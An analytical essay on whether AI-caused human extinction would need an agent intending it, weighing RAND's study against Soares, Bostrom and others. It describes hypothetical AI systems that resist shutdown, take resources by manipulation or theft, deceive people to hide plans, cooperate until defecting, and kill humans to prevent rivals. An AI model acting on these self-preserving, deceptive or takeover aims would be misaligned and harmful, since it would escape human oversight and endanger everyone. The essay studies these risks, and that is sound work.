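# Does human extinction require an agent that pursues it? Intent, indifference and change in AI risk

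## What it means to pursue extinction, and what it means to cause it without intent

Human extinction would be the death of every living human. Hundreds of scientists, software developers and public figures have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), the usual reply is "But how?" Part of any answer is whether an AI system, or a person using one, would have to intend extinction, or whether it could result from actions taken for other reasons or from changes that nobody chose.

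Two extinct animals illustrate the difference. The great auk was a large flightless seabird of the North Atlantic. People hunted it for meat and, by the 1700s, also for the European feather trade. *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026) gives 1844 as the year hunters killed the last confirmed bird, in Iceland. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed over the American plains in the billions. Settlers fought it with floods, fire and dynamite, with no noticeable effect, yet it was gone within about thirty years of a record swarm in 1875. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, writing in High Country News in 2003, attributed its extinction to farming. Between outbreaks the locusts withdrew to a few river valleys in Wyoming and Montana, which settlers turned into farmland without knowing what they were destroying.

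### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Writers on AI risk use several terms for very bad outcomes, and the terms are easy to confuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three.

Humanity is extinct only when no human is alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a pathogen lethal to 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, but it will be if nobody finds a remedy.

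Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology, production and institutions that keep today's global society running. Some people survive it, and they might rebuild over decades or centuries, or they might have permanently lost the means to do so.

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people may survive, even in comfort. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and it distinguishes two economic forms. In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In the more severe form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks wealthy by the usual measures.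 Only the absolute form comes close to threatening survival on its own.

Evidence that AI could cause one of these outcomes is therefore not evidence that it could cause another. People live all over the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that could wreck every government and power grid would still need some further mechanism to reach everybody. The inference fails in the other direction too: extinction need not pass through a stage of collapse, and people could lose their influence for good without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki make the point with conditional probabilities. If F is some hazardous process involving AI, then

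P(F and extinction) = P(F) × P(extinction given F)

and an argument that F is likely bears only on the first factor. With invented figures, if F had a one in ten chance of happening, and one such event in a hundred left no survivors, the chance of extinction through F would be one in a thousand. Collapse and disempowerment have conditional probabilities of their own, and nobody can read one off another.

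Two umbrella terms therefore need care. "Existential catastrophe" usually covers all three outcomes when they are permanent, so an estimate of existential risk is not an estimate of extinction risk. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean an event that kills all *or almost all* humans, and several of their scenarios end with most people dead without specifying what happens to the rest. They also exclude a decline through falling births, which would count as extinction if it continued until no one was left.

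### Five grades of involvement

An agent can be involved in an extinction more or less closely. From most to least:

1. Extinction as a goal. The agent aims at a world without people. Critch and Tsimerman imagine small groups who come to want humanity destroyed and have AI assistants to help them. They note that groups which regard extinction as a good outcome already exist, and name the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.
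2. Extinction as a means. The agent aims at something else, and getting rid of people helps. The AI researcher Nate Soares gives an example in *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?*: a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might kill humanity because people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, and the second might be a rival.
3. Extinction as a foreseen side effect. In another of Soares's examples an AI encloses the sun to collect its energy, and the Earth freezes. The AI can predict the deaths, but its plan does not depend on them.
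4. Extinction as an unforeseen side effect. The settlers who farmed the locusts' valleys are the model here.
5. Change with no agent behind it. An asteroid strike would qualify, but the cases that matter for AI involve a great many agents, none of whom does anything that would end the species by itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and governments replacing people with AI one decision at a time, until AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials and many people can no longer afford necessities.

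Pursuing extinction means acting in order to bring it about. Of the cases on the list, only extinction as a goal and extinction as a means count as pursuit.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a means and a foreseen side effect, because an agent may do much the same thing with the same knowledge in either case. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the agent would do about survivors. If some people lived on underground after the sun went dark, the AI collecting solar energy would have lost nothing, and it would have no reason to look for them unless they had something it could use. An AI that killed people to prevent them from building a rival would have a reason to look, at least for anyone still able to build one. Even that AI only needs people to be unable to build a competitor, which might not require killing everyone, so a plan can include mass killing as a means without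 including extinction.

A side effect is foreseen if the agent knows it will happen, and unforeseen otherwise. If a settler had learned that his ploughing was wiping out the locusts and carried on, their extinction would have been a foreseen side effect. Because the locusts damaged his wheat, he might have ploughed faster to get rid of them, and then he would have been pursuing their extinction.

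Cases with no agent behind them are the hardest to separate from other kinds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which treats intent as one of several dimensions of a risk, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. But the people involved make deliberate decisions, and some of them may see where those decisions lead. In Critch and Tsimerman's main unintentional scenario, landowners find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pay better than crops, agriculture disappears, and most of the remaining humans starve. Nobody in the scenario aims to kill humanity, but many people accept the outcome as an inevitable side effect of progress, so it is partly a foreseen side effect and partly a change with no agent behind it.

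Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional if an intent to kill lay behind it, even if somebody meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result. They compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which the deaths of bystanders killed in a murder count as murder too. By their definition, a war between states whose automated drones escalate until almost nobody is left is an intentional omnicide. It is not pursuit in the sense used here, since each state was trying to defend its territory and none was trying to end the species. Their definition may well be the better one for assigning blame.

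### Hunters, competitors and enemies

Killing individuals on purpose is different from trying to make their species extinct. The feather traders killed great auks for their feathers, and the loss of the species ended their supply. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes the same point about the sea mink, which hunters wiped out although nobody "sought to exterminate" it. Neither extinction is therefore a clear case of pursuit.

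The locust is odd in the opposite way, because many people wanted it gone. Charles Riley, in *The Rocky Mountain Locust* (1880), an extract from a report of the United States Entomological Commission, named as an unsolved problem "how best to destroy the insect in its native or permanent breeding-grounds". If Lockwood is right, farmers then destroyed it there by accident. Whether an extinction was pursued depends on why people took the action that caused it, so wanting a species to disappear, or even planning for it, does not make the extinction that follows a pursued one.

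A superior competitor need not be hostile. When one population uses up the resources that another needs, the second may disappear even if the first has no attitude towards it. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. The AI systems that outbid people for land and energy in the account by Kulveit and colleagues are competitors of this kind. An AI system's intelligence also does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats it as conceivable that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can be brilliant at mathematics while having little influence outside the setting in which people use it.

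An AI system could have an objective without having anything like human malice. A chess program ranks moves by how well they serve the objective of winning, and nobody thinks it resents its opponent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI system could likewise favour harmful actions for reasons that don't involve hatred, fear or consciousness. A system could also pursue extinction as a step towards some other objective, without any feelings about people. Vermeer writes of a "superevil AI", but his analysis requires the AI to have an objective to cause extinction, not to be malicious.

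An AI system's "objective" can mean the score that developers use to train it, the instruction that a user gives it, or the goal that best describes its behaviour in use, and these can all differ. Rewarding a system for scoring points during training does not show that it will seek points after deployment.

### Optimisers, indifference and shared means

An optimiser is a system that selects actions by how well they serve some objective. In the simplest model, it estimates the expected value of each available action and takes the one with the highest. Anything the objective leaves out affects the choice only through its effect on what the objective includes.

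An agent is indifferent to human survival if it gives that survival no weight in itself, for or against, when choosing actions. Soares describes an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity" but still kills people to forestall a rival. Indifference rules out extinction as a goal in itself but not as a means to another goal, so an indifferent agent can still pursue extinction.

Indifferent people mostly leave others alone, but an indifferent AI might not. Soares argues that a fully indifferent AI would have no reason to ignore the living world just because the sun holds far more energy. It would consider only whether harvesting living things yields more energy than it uses, and if so, it could take both. An AI that gave human survival even a little positive weight would not be indifferent in this sense, and might choose differently.

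Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because those means are useful for many goals. Sienicki and Sienicki review the formal work behind this claim and accept it only conditionally, because whether a resource is worth acquiring depends on the agent's objective, what the agent must give up to get it, and the alternatives.

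### Three positions

Vermeer's team at RAND began from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, and examined whether it could do so through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, and that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

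On another view, a sufficiently powerful system that was indifferent to people would be enough to cause human extinction. Soares argues for this and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who said of such an AI that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) analyses a strong form of the idea, the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction.

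Kulveit and colleagues represent the remaining view, that competition and dependence could cause human extinction with no agent aiming at anything dangerous and "without any coordinated power-seeking". They argue mainly about disempowerment, and add that it could plausibly lead to extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, calls the process they describe "systemic drift", in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

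## The case that only a deliberate pursuer could end the species

People live in deserts, on Arctic coasts and on remote islands, and the species has come through ice ages, plagues and world wars. Some writers infer that it would also come through the arrival of something more capable than people, unless the newcomer set out to destroy them. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. People are numerous, dispersed and adaptable.
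2. Because they are, any change in their circumstances, however great, leaves some of them alive.
3. The arrival of a successor such as advanced AI is a change in their circumstances.
4. Therefore its arrival, taken alone, would leave some people alive.
5. Survivors disappear only if something goes after them.
6. Therefore a successor could end the species only by pursuing its extinction.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Hardly anyone disputes that people are numerous and dispersed. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the whole range of environments that people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and outrun the human ability to learn about the threat and respond. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that some potential catastrophes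 are nevertheless so large that people could not at present avoid or defend against them. He therefore accepts that people are hard to wipe out but does not accept that every change would leave survivors.

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000, in line with Vermeer's figure of more than 800,000. To leave only 4,000, roughly the number he thinks could revive the species, it would have to kill 99.99995 per cent. The difference is only about one in ten thousand of the people alive at the start, but they matter so much to the argument because they are the hardest to reach: islanders, crews at sea, and communities that shut themselves off in time.

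However, the total can be misleading, because the species' survival depends on how many survivors live close enough together to feed one another and raise children. If deaths fell evenly, a town of ten thousand would have one inhabitant left, and 830,000 people scattered like that across the world might never find each other. Real disasters tend to spare some places almost entirely, which is better for the species than an even scatter of the same number of survivors.

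A more careful version of the argument does not assume that people are indestructible. Suppose a successor takes over land and energy for its own projects. It would gain most by taking the places with the most resources and least by taking a fishing village on a cold coast. Each further displacement would yield less and might take more effort, so a system with no interest in extinction would have a reason to stop before it reached the last people. A system that wanted everyone dead would continue. This is a good argument about an agent that takes over one place at a time, but it does not apply to a change that affects every place at once, such as a change in the atmosphere, because the successor would not have to decide separately whether to displace the village.

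The human record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Any species that can review its past will find that it has survived everything so far, whether it was robust or lucky. Past disasters also either ended, as epidemics did, which let people recover, or left people somewhere to go, as when the ice advanced. A successor might stay and keep changing the conditions people were trying to adapt to.

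### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One good counterexample would refute it, but a scenario that ended only in global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not count. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, took three hazards that people already regard as threats to the species and worked out whether an AI could use each one to kill everybody. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the paper at length.

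The team could find "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the blasts, fallout and cold would most likely leave survivors. People are too spread out, and there are too few weapons to ruin all usable farmland. The team also thought that present safeguards keep AI from causing any use of nuclear weapons. The Associated Press notes in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that this could change if governments build AI models into nuclear decision-making or if models gain unauthorised access.

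Disease worried the team more. They judged that near-total lethality was probably achievable, and that the main obstacle to extinction was the communities that would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. An AI would have to take further action against each of them after the people who kept its own power and computing equipment running had died, and the team expected that infrastructure to shut down. They could not rule out this route to extinction or determine whether it was likely.

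The remaining hazard was climate. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if AI sped it up, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. Deliberate heating on a far greater scale could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said they were unclear about what role AI would play.

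From the three cases they drew four requirements. To cause extinction, an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not find it out;
- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four requirements would fail. The chance of an AI having all four depends on how closely they are related. If each had one chance in ten and they were unrelated, the chance of all four would be one in ten thousand. But an AI able to deceive people well enough to hide a plan might use the same skill to gain control of physical systems. If the first requirement had one chance in ten and each of the others, given those before it, had one chance in two, the chance of all four would be one in eighty. These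 figures are only illustrations. Vermeer describes his team as sceptical of the value of numerical forecasts for policy.

He also calls all four requirements "capabilities", but an objective is not a capability. A system might become able to control machinery, deceive people and maintain itself without aiming at extinction, and those who disagree with RAND's conclusion about intent think such a system could still be lethal.

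According to the RAND report, extinction is implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and the actor might be an AI. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) gives a more reassuring account of the study, reporting that all three threats "require human action" and concluding that the people behind AI are the ones to worry about. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI that met all four requirements, "perhaps even unintentionally". So a developer could accidentally produce a system that pursues extinction, even if extinction itself requires intent.

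### How far the finding reaches

Vermeer says his team investigated only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. That was a sensible way to limit the work, but it also limits what the team's scenarios can show about the first requirement. Any scenario that starts with an attempt at extinction will include an objective of extinction. If the team had no other support for the requirement, it would be reporting an assumption as a result.

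In two of the cases, the argument does rest on something else. In the disease case, the team's reason is that somebody would have to go after isolated communities. Here the premise about survivors looks strong, since isolation has a fair chance of protecting people from an epidemic that nobody is directing.

In the climate case, nobody goes after survivors, because nowhere is left for them to live. The team requires intent for a different reason: an AI heating the planet on this scale would have to hide its work from people, and hiding is deliberate. That is reasonable in the world as it is, but it assumes that people can stop what they can see. If AI systems had already taken over the relevant industries, or if governments no longer had effective power over them, the AI would not need to hide anything, and this reason for requiring intent would no longer apply.

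Even people who still have power do not always stop a harmful process they can see happening. Climate change is a side effect of human activity, and people have known about it for decades without stopping it. A defender of RAND's conclusion can reply that people would react much more strongly to heating fast enough to threaten everyone's life than they have to gradual warming. That is probably right, but it means the species' survival depends on politics as well as on numbers and dispersal.

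One passage in the report is in tension with the premise that survivors disappear only if something pursues them. The team writes, as quoted by The Sociable, that social collapse and a drastic fall in population would leave people more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so there could be "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population". If so, an AI, or a war fought with AI, could reduce humanity to a remnant without aiming at extinction, and a later event unrelated to AI could kill the survivors. This is compatible with Vermeer's view, since he writes only that a few thousand people could revive the species, not that they would. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly count preserving the capacity to recover among the factors that determine how severe an AI failure becomes.

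The study also considers only hazards that exist today, and in each of its three scenarios an AI uses the hazard more or less as a weapon. It does not examine a world in which machines run most of the economy and solar panels have replaced crops, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. Its conclusion about intent covers "the three scenarios examined in this study", and it cannot establish that every other route would need intent. The study supports the narrower claim that, with known hazards and people still largely in charge, extinction would take a determined effort.

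### The reply to RAND, and some answers

Critics of the study ask why a very advanced AI would use only hazards that people have already thought of. They say RAND's team tried to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than themselves. One reply is that the team deliberately limited its scope, and that even a very intelligent system has a limited set of physical tools. Another is that nobody can check an appeal to unknown methods. Vermeer, quoted by the L.A. Times columnist, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly calls for claims that someone could prove or disprove.

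That complaint is fair against anyone who puts a confident figure on extinction. It is just as fair against the claim that *only* a pursuer could end the species, because that claim covers every possible route, including those nobody has described. The narrower claim that no known hazard would cause extinction by accident is much easier to defend.

The critics' main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people by one count, and the Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered. That is about one death for every eight thousand people, not counting the soldiers who had already died in the fighting. If an AI could take control of humanity by killing a similarly small share of people, it would not need to kill eight billion people in one campaign. It could cause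 extinction afterwards, by any means and over any length of time.

Defenders of RAND answer that gaining control does not make any given weapon more destructive, and that the team was asking what it would take to kill everyone, not to rule them. The critics respond that a population unable to resist is also unable to protect its last members. They seem to be right, and this removes most of the need for concealment that RAND's team relied on in the climate case. But whether an occupier who controls a country goes on to kill its people depends on what the occupier wants, and the critics write of extinction following takeover if the AI desires it. Their reply shows that takeover would make extinction easier for an AI that pursues it, but not that an AI with other aims would cause it.

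The critics also doubt that an AI would have to wait for capable robots, since it could hire or persuade people to do physical work. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, tells Scripps News that he finds it easy to imagine a much more strategic AI tricking somebody into dangerous laboratory work. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks such work would more likely fail, because so many steps have to be done correctly and in the right order. Hired or deceived people might give an AI control over physical systems, but they could not help it operate without human maintainers, because they would be among the people it was killing.

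### AI's dependence on people

Another sceptical argument centres on that last requirement. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues regard extinction by a rogue superintelligence as possible but extremely unlikely. They respond to the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Past extinctions, they write, generally came from environmental change, and plants helped to cause one of the largest. When one species did destroy another, it was by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat the other depended on.

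They argue that none of these routes is open to AI "as it stands". AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with energy, raw materials, chips and networks. It cannot physically hunt anyone, although they accept that an AI with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction could kill many people. People control its effect on the climate, since "data centers do not build themselves". A superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people and try to preserve them, so they think cooperation between AI and people is far more likely than competition.

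Their essay therefore accepts that a species can die out without a pursuer, through competition or changes to its habitat. They claim that AI cannot cause extinction in these ways while people maintain it. They allow that this would change if the whole chain of production, from mining and shipping to power stations and chip factories, ran without people. Then, they write, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources, and kill them. But by their own account of past extinctions, full automation would also make possible a competition for resources that requires no decision to kill.

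Opponents reply that dependence is temporary. Firms and governments have reasons to automate, because each step saves money or gives them an advantage over a rival. Richards and colleagues see these steps as checkpoints where people could intervene, and they expect the process to be long. But a checkpoint protects people only if someone is willing to stop there, and whoever stops gives the advantage to a rival who carries on.

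Dependence also protects fewer people than it might seem to. An AI system that needs miners, engineers and grid operators also needs the farmers, doctors and teachers who support them. That is many more people than its own workforce, but it could still be far fewer than the present 8.3 billion. The expectation that a superintelligence would look after people to secure its own supplies also assumes that it would value its continued operation. That assumption is a good part of instrumental convergence, which could endanger people in a fully automated economy.

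A cruder protection requires no foresight from the AI. An AI that depended on people to keep it running would stop working if it killed too many of them, and any killing that depended on the AI would stop too. RAND's team relied on this in the disease case. This protection would not stop damage that continued by itself after the machines had failed.

How much of this still holds depends partly on when it was written. In 2023 Richards and colleagues described AI's carbon emissions as minuscule beside those of the computing sector as a whole, and they expected large gains in efficiency. By 2026 the L.A. Times columnist, who dismisses the fear of extinction, was listing environmental damage from "massive data centers" among the industry's real, present-day harms. That change reflects the industry's growth and isn't evidence that its energy use threatens anyone's survival. Richards and colleagues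 also judged that robotics was progressing far more slowly than AI. Two years later RAND's team still thought an AI without human help would need generally capable robots, and they still expected AI's infrastructure to fail without people. AI therefore still depended on people in 2025, but this could change as technology develops, and any estimate that relies on it needs rechecking as machines take over more physical work.

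### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

If only a pursuer could end the species, the risk of extinction from AI depends largely on whether capable AI systems would become pursuers. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Intelligence helps an agent get what it wants, but those wants have to come from somewhere else. In people, the desire for power over others plausibly comes from their history as social primates, among whom high rank brought rewards. An AI system has no such history. Richards and colleagues similarly suggest that people see evolution as a struggle between species partly because of their own past as primates.

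Combined with the argument for a necessary pursuer, this is fairly comforting. If extinction needs an agent that pursues it, and intelligence alone does not create one, then preventing extinction by AI means stopping people from building or instructing an AI to pursue it. Many AI researchers worry more about people using AI against their adversaries than about AI acting alone, according to CityNews.

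The claim about intelligence seems sound, but it is a much stronger argument against an AI pursuing extinction as a goal in itself than as a means to something else. An AI with no taste for power might still remove people who could build it a rival, as in Soares's example. An AI without a primate past could also acquire harmful objectives from training or a user's instructions. Those who think indifference would be enough to cause extinction do not assume that the AI wants to dominate anyone.

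Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, has offered a different reassurance, that advanced AI would lose interest in people and turn to matters of its own. If extinction needs a pursuer, that is good news, because a system with no interest in people has no motive to hunt down the last of them. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, who does not believe the doomsday scenarios, is less sure that a lack of interest is safe. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his book on AI, Stock says he thinks AI has no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. Yet he also finds it plausible that within 200 years superintelligences might see people as ants and could dispose of them "even inadvertently", and he asks how much anyone worries about destroying a hornet nest.

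## The case that indifference is enough

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares compares humanity's position to that of ants under a skyscraper. The builders have nothing against the ants, but they want a building where the ants happen to live. He prefers this comparison to one with hornet nests, which people usually destroy on purpose.

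Behind the comparison is an argument with four premises:

1. People build an AI whose objective gives human survival no weight.
2. More matter and energy would help the AI to serve that objective, whatever it is, and there is no amount at which the AI has enough.
3. The AI has the power to take them, and people cannot stop it.
4. Taking them destroys something that human life needs everywhere, such as a bearable temperature.
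5. Therefore everyone dies, although nobody aimed at that.

The conclusion follows if the premises are all true of the same system, so the dispute is about whether they would be.

### From a chess robot to open-ended expansion

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he disputed the assumption that an AI with harmless goals would itself be harmless. His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A sufficiently capable robot of this kind would resist being switched off, because it could no longer play. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources to play more or better chess.

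Omohundro's reason for treating such a system as an optimiser comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A rival who notices can profit from this. Omohundro thinks a system able to improve itself would look for such inconsistencies and remove them. In the limit, it would be an optimiser that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how well an outcome serves its goal.

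Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal. Omohundro says of an agent acquiring them that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists ways an AI might get resources that others hold: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Since trade is on the list, the usefulness of resources does not by itself make an AI violent. Much depends on which method uses the fewest of the AI's own resources. Omohundro also describes his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so careful designers might be able to counteract them.

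In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) separates instrumental convergence from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, two claims that Omohundro had not distinguished. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis fits Pinker and LeCun's point that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, but it also implies that intelligence does not bring kindness.

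Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in tax returns to avoid trouble that would disrupt their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI could likewise acquire resources to serve its other goals, without any urge to have them.

The second premise requires that the AI never have enough resources, not just that resources be useful to it. Bostrom argues that this can be true even of an AI whose goal seems to set a limit, such as making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that it really has. To use invented figures, one check might raise its confidence from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the next to 99.99. Each check adds about a tenth of what the last one added, but the gain never reaches zero, so an AI that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do and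 checking has no downside by its own standard. If further expansion were even slightly bad by that standard, the AI would stop at some point.

Bostrom also argues that caring less about the distant future would not stop an AI from expanding, because it would discount the future drawbacks of expansion at the same rate as the future benefits, leaving the comparison between them unchanged. Caring only about its home planet would not stop it either, since it could use resources from elsewhere to defend that planet.

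All this applies most clearly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology that lets it expand using few resources. Bostrom says that an agent without such technology may find expansion not worth the resources, and that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates its reasons for expanding in ways nobody fully understands. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, draws the bolder conclusion that instrumental convergence gives reason to think "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment, so extinction does not have to be the default even if Bostrom is right.

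For the third premise, that an AI would have the power to take what it needs, Yudkowsky relied on a technological leap. In the chapter he drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains his sentence about atoms, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI able to build machinery at the scale of molecules. It could rearrange matter to suit its objective without robot armies or blackmail, and people would die unless the objective took account of the effects on them. This explains why an AI with that much power would not have to fight anyone, but it does not show that an AI would get that much power.

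### Would an AI really give people no weight?

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted in a *Book review* on the site GreaterWrong, they write that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. A page of the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, explains that the title does not express complete certainty and compares it to a shout to a friend who is about to drink poison. According to the same page, the most likely outcome is that the AI uses up the Earth for resources while pursuing some goal, and humanity dies in the process.

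Soares expects indifference because developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them part by part. They set up a training process that adjusts a system until it performs well, and they have little insight into what the process has produced. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet and fatty food because that taste led them to eat well in their surroundings, but their descendants invented junk food. Humans also invented birth control, even though selection favoured reproduction.

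Before contraceptives existed, an observer could not have told whether humans cared about reproducing or about things that happened to go with it, because either would have led to the same behaviour. Soares thinks the same problem arises with helpful chatbots, which would behave well in training whether they cared about users or had other drives that overlapped with being helpful. He therefore looks at cases where these motives would lead to different behaviour. He says chatbots have encouraged users who were losing touch with reality, although the same systems, when asked what to do about such a person, recommend telling them to get some sleep.

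This is fair evidence that training can produce something other than what developers intended, but much weaker evidence that training will produce an AI that gives people no weight. Evolution failed only partly with humans, since people use contraception but a great many still want children.

Soares replies that a little care might not save anyone. Humans found wolves somewhat useful and likable, and bred them into dogs. An AI that cared about something rather like people might likewise remake people into whatever it preferred. In the discussion below his 2023 post *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?*, he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he does not count a world of replicas as survival. He is right if the original humans are dead. Wolves are an imperfect example, though, because they still exist alongside dogs.

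### By-product and precaution

The 2023 post has a narrower aim than the book. Soares wrote it to explain why an AI that was *wholly* indifferent to people would kill them, and he says in the comments that this alone does not show that people will probably die. He gives two explanations, and the AI pursues people's deaths in only one of them.

In one version of the argument, people die as a by-product of an AI's expansion. Human bodies would be a poor source of material, although Yudkowsky's remark about atoms makes this sound like a plan to harvest them. At 60 kilograms each, 8.3 billion people together weigh less than one ten-trillionth as much as the Earth. Soares's argument that an AI could kill everyone by using the sun does not depend on harvesting bodies. Even an AI that did harvest them would not necessarily be pursuing extinction; it would resemble the traders who killed great auks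 for their feathers.

He also thinks the living world as a whole would be worth burning for energy. He estimates, from memory and without rechecking, he says, that burning the life on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day. An AI that used all life on Earth as fuel would therefore make a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight. Even that could be reason enough for an AI that gives life no weight, but a smaller gain is more easily outweighed.

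Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error in his reply below the post. He finds it much more plausible that an AI would wreck the Earth's climate as a by-product of very rapid industrial growth than that it would enclose the sun. The AI would save time by not keeping the planet habitable while it builds.

Soares's other explanation is that an AI would kill people as a precaution, to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. An AI that did this would be pursuing human deaths, at least those of anyone able to build one. He argues that killing people would be easier than monitoring them forever while they tried to evade it. Bostrom had already given both explanations in a footnote: people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

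Those who think indifference is enough therefore accept that an AI might pursue extinction, but they deny that it would have to start out hostile. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people while cooperation produces more digits, and turns on them once it expects that destroying them would produce more. RAND's team listed an objective of causing extinction as a separate requirement for a dangerous AI. If Bostrom is right, a change in circumstances could lead an AI to adopt that objective without anyone having supplied it. Developers who tested the AI while it still depended on people might find no trace of the objective.

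Precaution is most convincing as an explanation while an AI is still weak enough for people to threaten it. Christiano thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, whereas a very powerful one could protect itself with very little effort. Extinction as a by-product is most convincing when the AI is very powerful, since only such a system could transform the whole planet. The two explanations therefore cover different stages of an AI's rise, and together they make a stronger case than either would alone.

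However, the two explanations are not independent, because both assume that the AI gives human survival no weight. Soares calls the outcome "overdetermined", which suggests that one explanation would hold if the other failed. But if the AI gave survival some weight, and sparing people took as few resources as Christiano believes, neither the extra fuel nor the resources saved on security would be likely to justify killing them. Christiano concludes that death through indifference alone is possible but less likely than three other routes: AI systems fighting one another and seizing what people need, a weak AI killing people during a takeover, and an AI with preferences that conflict with human survival. Soares doubts that AIs would fight for long over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

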